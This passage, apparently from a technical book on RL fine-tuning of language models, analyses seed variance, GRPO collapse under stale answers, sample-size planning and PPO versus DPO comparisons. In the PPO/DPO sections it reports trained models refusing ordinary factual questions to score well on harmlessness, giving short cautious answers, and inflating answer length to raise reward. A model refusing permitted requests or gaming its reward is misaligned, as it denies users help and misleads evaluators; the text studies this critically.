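The choice of seed can change a conclusion even when no run collapses. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how strongly a model's decisions depend on the reasoning it writes down. Three runs that rewarded accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three runs that rewarded faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each effect was statistically significant by that run's own test, but the accuracy reward produced effects in both directions. Someone who ran only its second seed would have drawn the opposite conclusion about that reward from someone who ran only its third.

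The median describes a typical run better than the mean does, because one collapsed run in three or four barely moves it. In the example, the median of three runs is a healthy score 84% of the time. The median is less helpful when exactly half the runs collapse. If two runs score 60 and two score 30, the median is 45, which no run scored. Since two of the four smallest summarization policies failed, their median would have this problem.

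Because the median can hide failures, a study should also report how many runs it started and how many failed. "One of four" is more informative than a large standard deviation, which could come from a single collapse or from wide variation between healthy runs. Researchers need to define failure before they see the results, or they could move the threshold to suit their conclusion. They could reasonably count a run as failed if its win rate is below that of the fine-tuned starting model, because PPO has then made the model worse. The count should include runs that the team stopped early or restarted, and the scores should come from the end of training, since the best checkpoint of a collapsed run may look healthy.

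*MLToolBench* follows several of these practices. It lists each seed's success rate beside the mean and standard deviation, tests the final checkpoint of every run, and doesn't use test results to choose among seeds or checkpoints.

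## When every seed collapses together, and when one run in three fails

Half of the smallest summarization policies collapsed, although they all shared a recipe. Collapse can also be far more consistent across seeds. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and repeated some settings with three seeds. In every repeated setting where one seed collapsed, all three did, in the same batch of answers.

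### GRPO with stale answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but has no value model. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ compares its reward with those of the whole group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a program checks eight answers to a problem and gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

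Generating answers is slow, and a batch has to wait for its longest one. Many developers therefore generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs, which is called asynchronous training. The generating copy of the policy receives new weights only once every $S$ updates, so the policy trains on stale answers, written by a version of itself up to $S-1$ updates old.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 prompts, with a clipping range of 0.2 and a KL weight of 0.001. They varied only $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$, and counted a sudden, severe drop in reward as a collapse. Both model sizes gave the results in the table, which shows the number of updates before collapse.

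| Updates between synchronizations ($S$) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the product $S\eta$ was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling $S$ roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. The team narrowed the gap between these two values with longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at $S = 32$. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, the model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

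Once a run is unstable, the time to collapse depends on the learning rate and not on $S$. In every collapsed Llama run,

$$t_{\text{collapse}} \times \eta = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on other mathematics problems with $S = 16$, followed the same law with a constant of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵.

A delayed collapse is easy to mistake for a stable run. At $S = 32$, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ postpones the collapse from update 64 to update 320. Rewards can rise in the meantime, so a developer who stopped at update 300 would conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem. The team also measured how similar successive gradients were in direction, but this gave little warning near the stability boundary. The similarity fell to about 0.05, as in stable runs, and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

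### Why the seeds agreed

Song and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter runs at $S = 32$ with three seeds, using four learning rates that had led to collapse and four that had not. The outcome was the same for all three seeds at every rate. Before the collapse, the three seeds' average rewards in each batch agreed to within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the reward fell in two stages with all three seeds.

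In their explanation, stale answers bias each update away from the one fresh answers would give. The bias can grow with the number of updates since the last synchronization times the learning rate, and it returns to zero when the generating copy receives new weights. If the bias pushes the policy further in the direction it was already moving, it can reinforce itself. Gradient noise breaks up this movement while $S\eta$ is small, but once $S\eta$ passes a threshold, the policy keeps its direction from one synchronization to the next.

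The team used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. When a weight's gradients keep the same sign, the weight moves by about one learning rate per update, however large the gradients are. The policy collapses when it has moved too far for the training objective to remain reliable. Greater staleness can't make the weights move faster, which would explain why the collapse time doesn't depend on $S$.

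Changing the seed changes the order of the problems and the sampled answers, which affect only the random part of this movement. A weight that takes 320 steps in one direction moves 320 step lengths, but if the directions are random it typically moves about 18. The shared drift is therefore much larger than the differences between seeds. This may also explain why stable runs can last so long. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, 1,400 random steps would move a weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the distance the weights had moved when the Llama models collapsed.

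The team did not test this mechanism directly. They didn't measure whether the bias reinforces earlier movement or whether the weights drift in a straight line. The agreement between seeds is also less exact than it sounds, because the team could only place each collapse within the 32 updates between synchronizations. At the highest learning rate, a collapse at update 2 would look the same as one at update 31. At the lowest learning rate, the collapses all fell between updates 289 and 320, so they agreed to within about 10%.

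Well above the stability boundary, the spread between seeds is close to zero because every run fails. Mixed outcomes are more likely near the boundary. All three seeds were stable at 8 × 10⁻⁸ and all three collapsed at 10⁻⁷, so any range in which the seed determines the outcome must lie mostly between these two rates.

The setup also varied less across these seeds than in the summarization study, because every run started from the same model and used the same exact check of the final answer.

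### Repeated passes over the same answers

Answers also become stale in synchronous training when the policy makes several updates on one batch. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, varied the number of passes over each batch while training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH with no KL penalty. In most configurations, GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes and had collapsed completely by 16. For the models without instruction tuning, accuracy on a MATH test set collapsed at 8 passes for the two smaller sizes and at 16 for the largest.

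The team then compared two ways of making several updates per batch. In a single pass, splitting the batch into as many as eight mini-batches and making one update on each did not cause collapse by itself. Eight passes over the whole batch also make eight updates, but training became unstable. The number of updates is therefore not enough to predict collapse. Different mini-batches contain different answers, so their errors partly cancel, while repeated passes push the same tokens in the same direction each time. This fits the idea that movement becomes dangerous when successive updates go in the same direction.

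The two sources of staleness add up. Four passes were safe on their own, but combining them with mini-batches could cause a collapse. A developer who tests each setting separately could therefore find both safe and still have the run collapse when using them together.

PPO's clipping does not prevent this build-up, because it removes a token's gradient outside the clipping range without pulling the token back. Çağatan and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic penalty:

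$$\rho_t \hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this expression is largest at a ratio of 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, the clipped objective would have a slope of zero, but this expression has a slope of −1.5, so the update pulls the ratio back towards 1.2. The ratios stayed closer to 1, and reward grew more slowly at first.

The penalty extended stable training but did not remove the limit. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models without instruction tuning still broke down at 16 passes, while the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable. The two models that broke down also did worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the penalty than with GRPO, and more often left answers incomplete or used the wrong language. The study ran each of its 80 combinations of settings only once, so another seed might shift the number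 of passes at which training fails.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

The mismatch that Qi and colleagues found between the generating and training programs can make even fresh answers behave like slightly stale ones.

Small per-token errors can add up in long answers. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. A typical token's ratio is then off by about 1%, far inside the clipping range. Over 10,000 tokens, if the differences are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 1, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. If the differences instead average 0.001 in one direction, they add up to 10, a factor of about 22,000. Clipping can't prevent either problem because it applies to each token separately.

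The mismatch can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small numerical difference can change which experts the model selects, and the token's probability may then jump. Verma describes this happening when developers compressed the generating copy's weights to make it faster. If outputs change after compression, Verma recommends first measuring the KL divergence from the uncompressed model's outputs and checking whether the selected experts have changed. The book also credits GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole answer, with stopping severe collapses in these models.

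Song and colleagues generated answers with one program, vLLM, and trained with another, so there was probably some mismatch between the two in all their runs. They applied no correction for it beyond GRPO's clipping, yet the runs with a small $S\eta$ remained stable. So mismatch alone was not enough to make these Llama models, which are not mixture-of-experts models, collapse within the length of the runs. It may still have made the policy less tolerant of stale answers, which the team could not rule out because they used the same software throughout.

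### From checkable answers to preference rewards

The collapses in these GRPO experiments all occurred on tasks where a program compared each final answer with a known solution, so the policy had no learned reward model to exploit. Most RLHF uses PPO with a learned reward model.

Çağatan and colleagues also ran one experiment with preference rewards, in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a learned reward model. They compared PPO's clipping with the quadratic penalty, using RLOO's leave-one-out advantages for both and keeping the other settings the same.

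| | Starting model | Clipping | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| Win rate corrected for answer length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Accuracy on IFEval | 59.6% | 47.0% | 55.6% |

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. With clipping, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off while the answers grew longer. Clipping and the quadratic penalty had similar raw win rates, but much of the gain with clipping came from length. This model's large updates led to over-optimization rather than the sudden collapse seen in the mathematics models, and the quadratic penalty reduced this over-optimization.

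The general mechanism should also apply to PPO in RLHF, because PPO also makes several updates on each batch and uses the same clipped ratio. More passes, larger batches split into more mini-batches, longer gaps between synchronizations and higher learning rates should all make collapse more likely. A developer who increases one of these can compensate by reducing another.

The numerical limits do not carry over to other setups. Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter PPO policy with 32 updates per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and obtained a usable model, whereas the Llama models collapsed at the first synchronization with the same two values. One reason may be that Lin's team computed each update from 32 answers and Song's team from 2,048. Gradients computed from fewer answers are noisier, and in Song's explanation noise makes it harder for a drift to persist. The KL penalty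 was also at least fifty times stronger in Lin's stable runs, although its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

PPO also has a value model, so it can fail in ways that GRPO cannot. A pair of settings that is safe for GRPO may therefore be unsafe for PPO, even with the same policy and data.

### One fine-tuning run in three

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives an example in which the seed did decide the result. Its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic in Greek. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from the second run.

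The repeated stage was supervised fine-tuning. Each run trained LoRA adapters on about 59,000 Greek reasoning examples, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The seed changed only the adapters' starting values and the order of the examples. This stage used no reinforcement learning, so the low score can't have come from a reward model, a value model or stale answers.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
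|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The second model had only partly collapsed. It still reasoned in Greek, at about the same length as the other two, and lost points mainly in logic and in following the requested answer format. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect badly formatted answers rather than an inability to solve the problems. In another version of the Greek model, later reinforcement learning reduced badly formatted answers from 24% to 2.5%, so reinforcement learning can correct a formatting weakness that is present when it starts.

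The study describes roughly one run in three as landing about 8 points low, but three runs are too few to establish that rate. With one failure in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 91%.

In RLHF, PPO may inherit such differences from the fine-tuned model it starts from, so a study that starts every PPO run from the same model may happen to use a poor one.

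### Seeds that differ by about a point

Other 2026 studies found much less variation when they repeated reinforcement learning from a shared starting model. The table compares them with the collapse experiment and the Greek study. All four used three seeds per setting.

| Study | Stage repeated | Source of the reward | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GRPO | Exact answer check | Same outcome at all eight learning rates |
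| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning | Success on machine-learning tasks | Standard deviation 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning | Tests of written programs | About 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters, 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Supervised fine-tuning | None | Standard deviation 4.4 points |

None of these figures comes from PPO with a learned reward model, so a developer can't assume that RLHF runs will also agree to within a point.

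In *MLToolBench*, a method that rewards individual tool calls as well as outcomes succeeded on 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of familiar kinds of tasks in three runs. The worst of these runs beat the best run with outcome rewards alone by 19 points. Three seeds are plenty for a difference that large, unless one of the methods has a rare failure that didn't occur in any of the runs.

The true spread may be somewhat larger than the spread measured in these runs. Each score comes from 250 attempts, ten at each of 25 tasks. If every attempt had an independent 48% chance of success, test noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.2 points, but the three runs with outcome rewards differed by only 1.0. Tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails reduce the noise. This probably explains part of the gap, and luck may explain some of the rest.

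How repeatable a recipe seems also depends on the measure, because runs with nearly the same overall score can behave differently. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the 32-billion-parameter models trained on the full set of tests passed 61.6% of problems, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On the hard problems, 49.0% of their programs gave a wrong result or crashed, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

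The coding study also provides an informal check of the collapse law. Its runs were asynchronous, with synchronization every 4 updates and a learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so $S\eta$ was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, well inside the range where the Llama models were stable. After the 6,000 updates of its 7-billion-parameter runs, the learning rate times the number of updates was about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, 26 times the total at which the unstable Llama models collapsed. This agrees with the finding that the law applies only to runs above the stability boundary, though the models and training recipes were different.

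The coding study also gives a rough upper limit on how often such runs fail. It repeated three reward settings at two model sizes, for 18 runs, and the close agreement between repeats suggests that none collapsed. If none did, and all 18 had the same chance of failure, that chance was below about 15% with 95% confidence.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers can use the spread between seeds to estimate how many runs they need. Suppose two methods each have $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each method's average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

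A conventional test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference $\Delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs for each method. Halving the difference multiplies the number of runs by four.

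Verma applies this rule to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, using a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference about 99. The formula reproduces the first two numbers directly. For the third, it gives 98.0 with rounded constants and 98.1 with more exact ones, and 98.1 rounds up to 99.

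Reducing the spread between runs by some factor saves as many runs as looking for an effect larger by the same factor. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a 2-point difference needs 4 runs per method instead of 99. Verma reports that one set of runs with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit runs. This reduced the runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. Compression may not reduce the spread elsewhere.

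The rule assumes that researchers already know $\sigma$. If they estimate it from the same runs, they need more runs to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes 17 runs per method instead of 16. The increase is proportionally larger with only a few runs, and the 4 runs in the example above become 5 or 6.

An estimate from a small pilot study is much less reliable. The Greek study's target is a 90% chance of detecting a difference, which raises the factor from 15.7 to 21. With its standard deviation of 4.4 points, it would need about 11 runs per method to detect a 6.3-point difference and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point one. But the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which corresponds to between 3 and about 400 runs per method for the 6.3-point difference. Even this wide interval is valid only if results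 follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful with two scores near 76 and one near 69.

### When the results fall into two clusters

The sample-size rule becomes unreliable when some runs collapse, because a small pilot can give badly wrong estimates of both the spread $\sigma$ and the difference $\Delta$ between methods. In the earlier PPO example, healthy runs score about 60% and a quarter of runs collapse to about 30%. If the other method always scores 55%, only PPO varies, so the comparison needs about $7.85\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ PPO runs.

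| What the researchers use to plan | PPO mean | PPO standard deviation | Runs the rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with three healthy runs | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot with one collapse in three | 50 | 17.3 | 95 |
| True values | 52.5 | 13.3 | 221 |

The two pilots are equally likely, at 42% each. After the first, the researchers would think that one run was enough and that PPO was 5 points better. After the second, they would plan for 95 runs and expect PPO to be 5 points worse. In fact, PPO's mean is 2.5 points lower, and they would need more than 200 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

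Researchers would do better to plan separately for measuring the quality of healthy runs and how often runs fail. Healthy runs often differ little, so five or six per method may be enough to compare their quality. Estimating the failure rate takes far more runs. If a quarter of runs collapse, researchers need 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. They need about 47 runs of each method for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 25% failure rate and a 5% one.

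## PPO and DPO trained on the same data

Most comparisons of PPO and DPO use one to three training runs per method, far too few to estimate a failure rate. Two studies ran each method with three seeds, and their results differ on which method varies more.

### How similar the trained weights are

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) wanted to let users adjust a model's helpfulness and caution after training. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then trained two copies of it on the same human comparisons. One copy learned to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair, and the other, trained with the labels swapped, learned to prefer the less helpful one. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a preference vector. Adding this vector to the fine-tuned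 model's weights makes the model more helpful without further training. They made a vector for harmlessness in the same way.

With $\theta_0$ as the fine-tuned model's weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ as those of the two copies, the vectors are

$$v_+ = \theta_+ - \theta_0, \qquad v_- = \theta_- - \theta_0, \qquad v = v_+ - v_- = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

The team built these vectors with both DPO and PPO, using three seeds for each method, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different seeds. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

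| Vector | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, normal labels ($v_+$) | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| Helpfulness, swapped labels ($v_-$) | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| Helpfulness vector ($v$) | 0.999 | 0.257 |
| Harmlessness, normal labels ($v_+$) | 0.998 | 0.896 |
| Harmlessness, swapped labels ($v_-$) | 0.998 | 0.877 |
| Harmlessness vector ($v$) | 0.999 | 0.208 |

The DPO runs reached nearly the same weights regardless of seed. The PPO runs differed more, but their similarities are very low only after the subtraction. Even a similarity of 0.257 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space of 8 billion weights would have a similarity very close to 0.

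A simple model shows how subtraction could magnify small differences. Suppose training moves the weights in three perpendicular directions. One movement is the same whichever way the labels point, another reverses when the labels are swapped, and the last is random and depends on the seed. Let $m^2$, $s^2$ and $n^2$ be their shares of the squared length of $v_+$ or $v_-$, so that they add up to 1. Before subtraction, the similarity between two seeds is $m^2 + s^2$. Subtraction cancels the common movement, doubles the one that reverses, and combines two independent random movements, so the similarity becomes

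$$\frac{4s^2}{4s^2 + 2n^2} = \frac{2s^2}{2s^2 + n^2}$$

For PPO's helpfulness runs, the similarity was about 0.90 before subtraction and 0.257 after. In this model, 88% of the squared movement was the same for both labelings, 10% was random, and less than 2% depended on the preference. Subtraction removes the shared 88%, leaving mostly noise. For DPO, $v_+$ and $v_-$ pointed in largely opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.711, so about 85% of the squared movement depended on the preference. The model predicts a similarity of 0.999 after subtraction, which matches the measured value.

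Liang and colleagues suggest that PPO varied more because it is sensitive to noise in the reward. The training settings may also have contributed. PPO's policy had a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times DPO's. The PPO runs also put a large weight, 16, on a term that usually represents ordinary language-model training mixed into PPO. Such training would push both copies in the same direction regardless of the labels.

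Similarity in weights is not a reliable measure of similarity in accuracy, because two models with quite different weights can give nearly the same answers, and a small change in the right place can ruin a model's output. The team's quality results come from single runs, so they don't show whether the PPO models differed in quality from seed to seed. Those results were also measured on models made by adding both vectors to the fine-tuned model, not on the PPO and DPO policies themselves.

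On Llama 3.1, learned preference models scored the model made from PPO vectors higher than the one made from DPO vectors, with 2.47 against 2.00 for helpfulness and 5.93 against 3.25 for harmlessness. But GPT-4o also rated how much each model refused to answer ordinary factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and PPO averaged 0.70 against 0.10 for DPO. A model can score well for harmlessness just by refusing, as Anthropic's early policies had shown. With Mistral 7B, PPO scored lower than DPO for helpfulness, with 0.32 against 1.34.

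### Three seeds in which PPO varied least

In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 12 training methods with three seeds each. They trained small adapters on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model using Anthropic's chat comparisons. PPO learned from a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and a larger one scored the final answers to about 8,200 test conversations. The study's own offline method, A-LoL, calculates an advantage for each existing answer and discards those with negative advantages.

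| Method | Average test reward | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 ± 3.5 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 5.9 |
| DPO without a reference model | 52.3 ± 1.4 | 90.5 ± 1.1 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 ± 1.9 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 ± 0.6 |

DPO's final reward varied more between seeds than that of supervised training, and so did its reward on validation conversations during training. The difference in final spread is weak evidence by itself. If two methods have the same true spread and normally distributed results, the chance that two groups of three runs differ this much in either direction is

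$$\frac{2}{1 + (0.8/0.5)^2} = 56\%$$

For DPO's spread of 0.8 and PPO's spread of 0.2, the chance is 12%. Their average rewards differ by 10.6 points, far more than either spread.

PPO had the smallest spread and the lowest average of all the trained methods. It consistently learned to write short, cautious answers. On conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, it scored 64.0 to DPO's 60.9. On the three sets of requests for help, however, it scored between 39.7 and 45.9, while DPO scored between 55.2 and 61.0.

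Baheti and colleagues, using three seeds, got answers of nearly the same length as the very short ones from Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run with Llama. Very short answers may therefore be a regular outcome of PPO with this kind of model and data, rather than the result of a single unlucky run. A separate 6-billion-parameter PPO model that Baheti and colleagues tested averaged 13.3 tokens per answer.

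The team tried four learning rates for PPO, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, using one seed. They trained with the best rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for 6,000 steps. Each step used 16 new answers, with four passes over them. This took about six times as long as offline training. They checked the policy every 100 steps on 280 validation conversations and tested the best checkpoint from each run.

PPO's validation reward rose for about 2,000 steps and then improved very slowly, so choosing the best checkpoint doesn't seem to have hidden a late collapse. The offline methods all shared one learning rate, so a lack of tuning doesn't obviously explain PPO's poor result. Other PPO settings may still have been unsuitable, such as the four passes over each small batch. Human raters compared the dataset's preferred answers only with those from DPO and versions of A-LoL, so PPO's low ranking depends on the reward model.

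### A small average advantage for PPO

PPO did better in a broader comparison by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started every run from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it separately on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, PPO's reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO, and PPO generated answers to the same prompts. The team tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores.

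The table shows how many points PPO scored above or below DPO.

| Training data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
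| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO and DPO scored almost the same on average in the other two categories, factual knowledge and instruction following. PPO did better in coding with every dataset. Its advantage in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose comparisons made both trained models much less safe than the starting model. With the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety.

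Ivison and colleagues found the overall difference statistically significant. The five averages in the table give a *t* statistic of 3.0, just above the 2.78 needed at the 5% level. The test accounts for some of the variation between training runs, because each dataset required new runs of both methods, but not for a rare collapse that didn't happen in any of them.

The results may also include an unplanned repeat of one PPO run. PPO trained on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main comparison, but the same setup has a score of 61.7 in a later experiment on training speed. If these are separate runs, the 0.5-point difference is nearly as large as PPO's average advantage over DPO. The choice of data mattered far more than either difference, since DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

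The team tuned both methods in pilot experiments with two of the datasets. For DPO they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, and the values that earlier work had recommended worked best. For PPO they tried four KL weights, several batch sizes and up to three epochs, or passes through the prompts. Training beyond one epoch didn't improve the results and sometimes made the policy collapse entirely, so they stopped after one. Making several passes over each batch of answers also destabilized training.

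Generating 512 answers at a time instead of 64 caused severe instability at first. The value model's loss fell too slowly for the model to give the policy reliable advantages. The program had been computing token probabilities and value predictions for the whole batch at once, so they were out of date for the later updates. Recomputing them before each update fixed the instability. Training then took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

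A later experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model includes a result that looks like a failure. The table shows the averages.

| Training of the Llama 3 model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 61.3 |
| DPO | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model, extra math and coding prompts | 58.9 |

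The last model scored lower than the one it started from. Its reasoning score was 40.6, while the PPO model trained without the extra prompts scored 60.8. The same change in prompts lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's average by only 0.4 points. With one result for each setup, it's unclear whether the prompts caused the drop or this run would have gone badly anyway.

### Tuning PPO until it wins

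Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* why DPO led many academic benchmarks when the best-known commercial chatbots used PPO. They concluded that researchers had often compared DPO with a poorly tuned PPO. With three changes, PPO outperformed DPO in all their dialogue and programming experiments.

The first change was to normalize the advantages, and the second was to use large batches, which reduce noise in each update. Ivison and colleagues' trouble with batches of 512 doesn't contradict this, because they split each batch into eight updates, so the later updates used older answers without being any less noisy. They recovered part of the lost performance when they also used more answers for each update.

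The third change was to let the reference model slowly follow the policy. Suppose that after every update the reference moves 1% of the way toward the policy. If the policy moves a distance $v$ per update in a constant direction, the gap between them settles where the reference moves just as fast:

$$0.01 \times \text{gap} = v, \quad \text{so} \quad \text{gap} = 100v$$

With a fixed reference, the gap would be $1{,}000v$ after 1,000 updates and would keep growing. Because the reference moves instead, the KL penalty limits how quickly the policy drifts more than how far it drifts in total. This gives PPO room to improve during a long run but weakens the protection against over-optimizing a flawed reward model.

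That risk is smaller on programming problems, where tests can replace the reward model. Ivison and colleagues point out that Xu's team relied on such ground-truth rewards. PPO's advantage on these tasks may not carry over to chat, where PPO learns from a reward model that makes mistakes.

The most prominent result is on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of them when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. The previous figure was 16.4%, from the 41-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's AlphaCode. This shows that PPO can produce a strong programming model, but AlphaCode wasn't trained with DPO, so the six-point gain doesn't show how PPO compares with DPO.

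Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO can end up favoring answers its data doesn't cover, and that it does better when the data resembles the model's own output. The original DPO paper had reported results as good as PPO's or better on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with little tuning. The two 2024 studies found that carefully tuned PPO gets better results than DPO, but they don't contradict the claim that DPO needs little tuning. Ivison and colleagues' search for DPO settings ended at ones already published, whereas their PPO runs needed several precautions to stay stable. Baheti and colleagues got much better results from DPO with standard settings than from PPO. A developer with little time for tuning may well get a better model from DPO, even if PPO can do better when an expert tunes it.

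### When PPO failed at every setting

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained small models to answer medical exam questions in their own words. They tried PPO in four configurations, with two learning rates, two KL weights and two limits on answer length. PPO diverged in all four, with the loss above 28.9 by step 31.

The four failures came from an unusually difficult setup. Everything ran on one GPU with a batch size of 1, and the reward was a single score from another language model acting as judge. If answers are independent, an update based on one answer is about 23 times as noisy as one based on 512, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Tanna and Jindal blame the value model, which had to turn one score per answer into advantages for every token. They limit their conclusion to this setup.

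Their DPO results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of 500 test questions for which the answer matched the correct one.

| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 | collapsed |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 |

DPO scored 8 points below supervised fine-tuning on Phi-3 and 14.5 below on Qwen, but 7 points above it on Llama. It always beat the model without any training on the task, so the two low scores are disappointing results more than collapses. Each DPO score comes from one seed. On Phi-3 and Llama, the supervised and GRPO scores are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. If DPO varied as little, the choice of seed could not explain differences of 7 to 14.5 points.

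The DPO data was also weak. Tanna and Jindal picked the rejected answers at random from the wrong options in the exam, and many of these may have been easy to tell from the right one. PPO learned from the judge's scores instead of these pairs. Because the two methods learned from different information about the same questions, the results can't show which would do better with equally good feedback.

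GRPO collapsed on the Qwen model at every learning rate and KL weight the team tried, even though it has no value model.

### One learning rate for three methods

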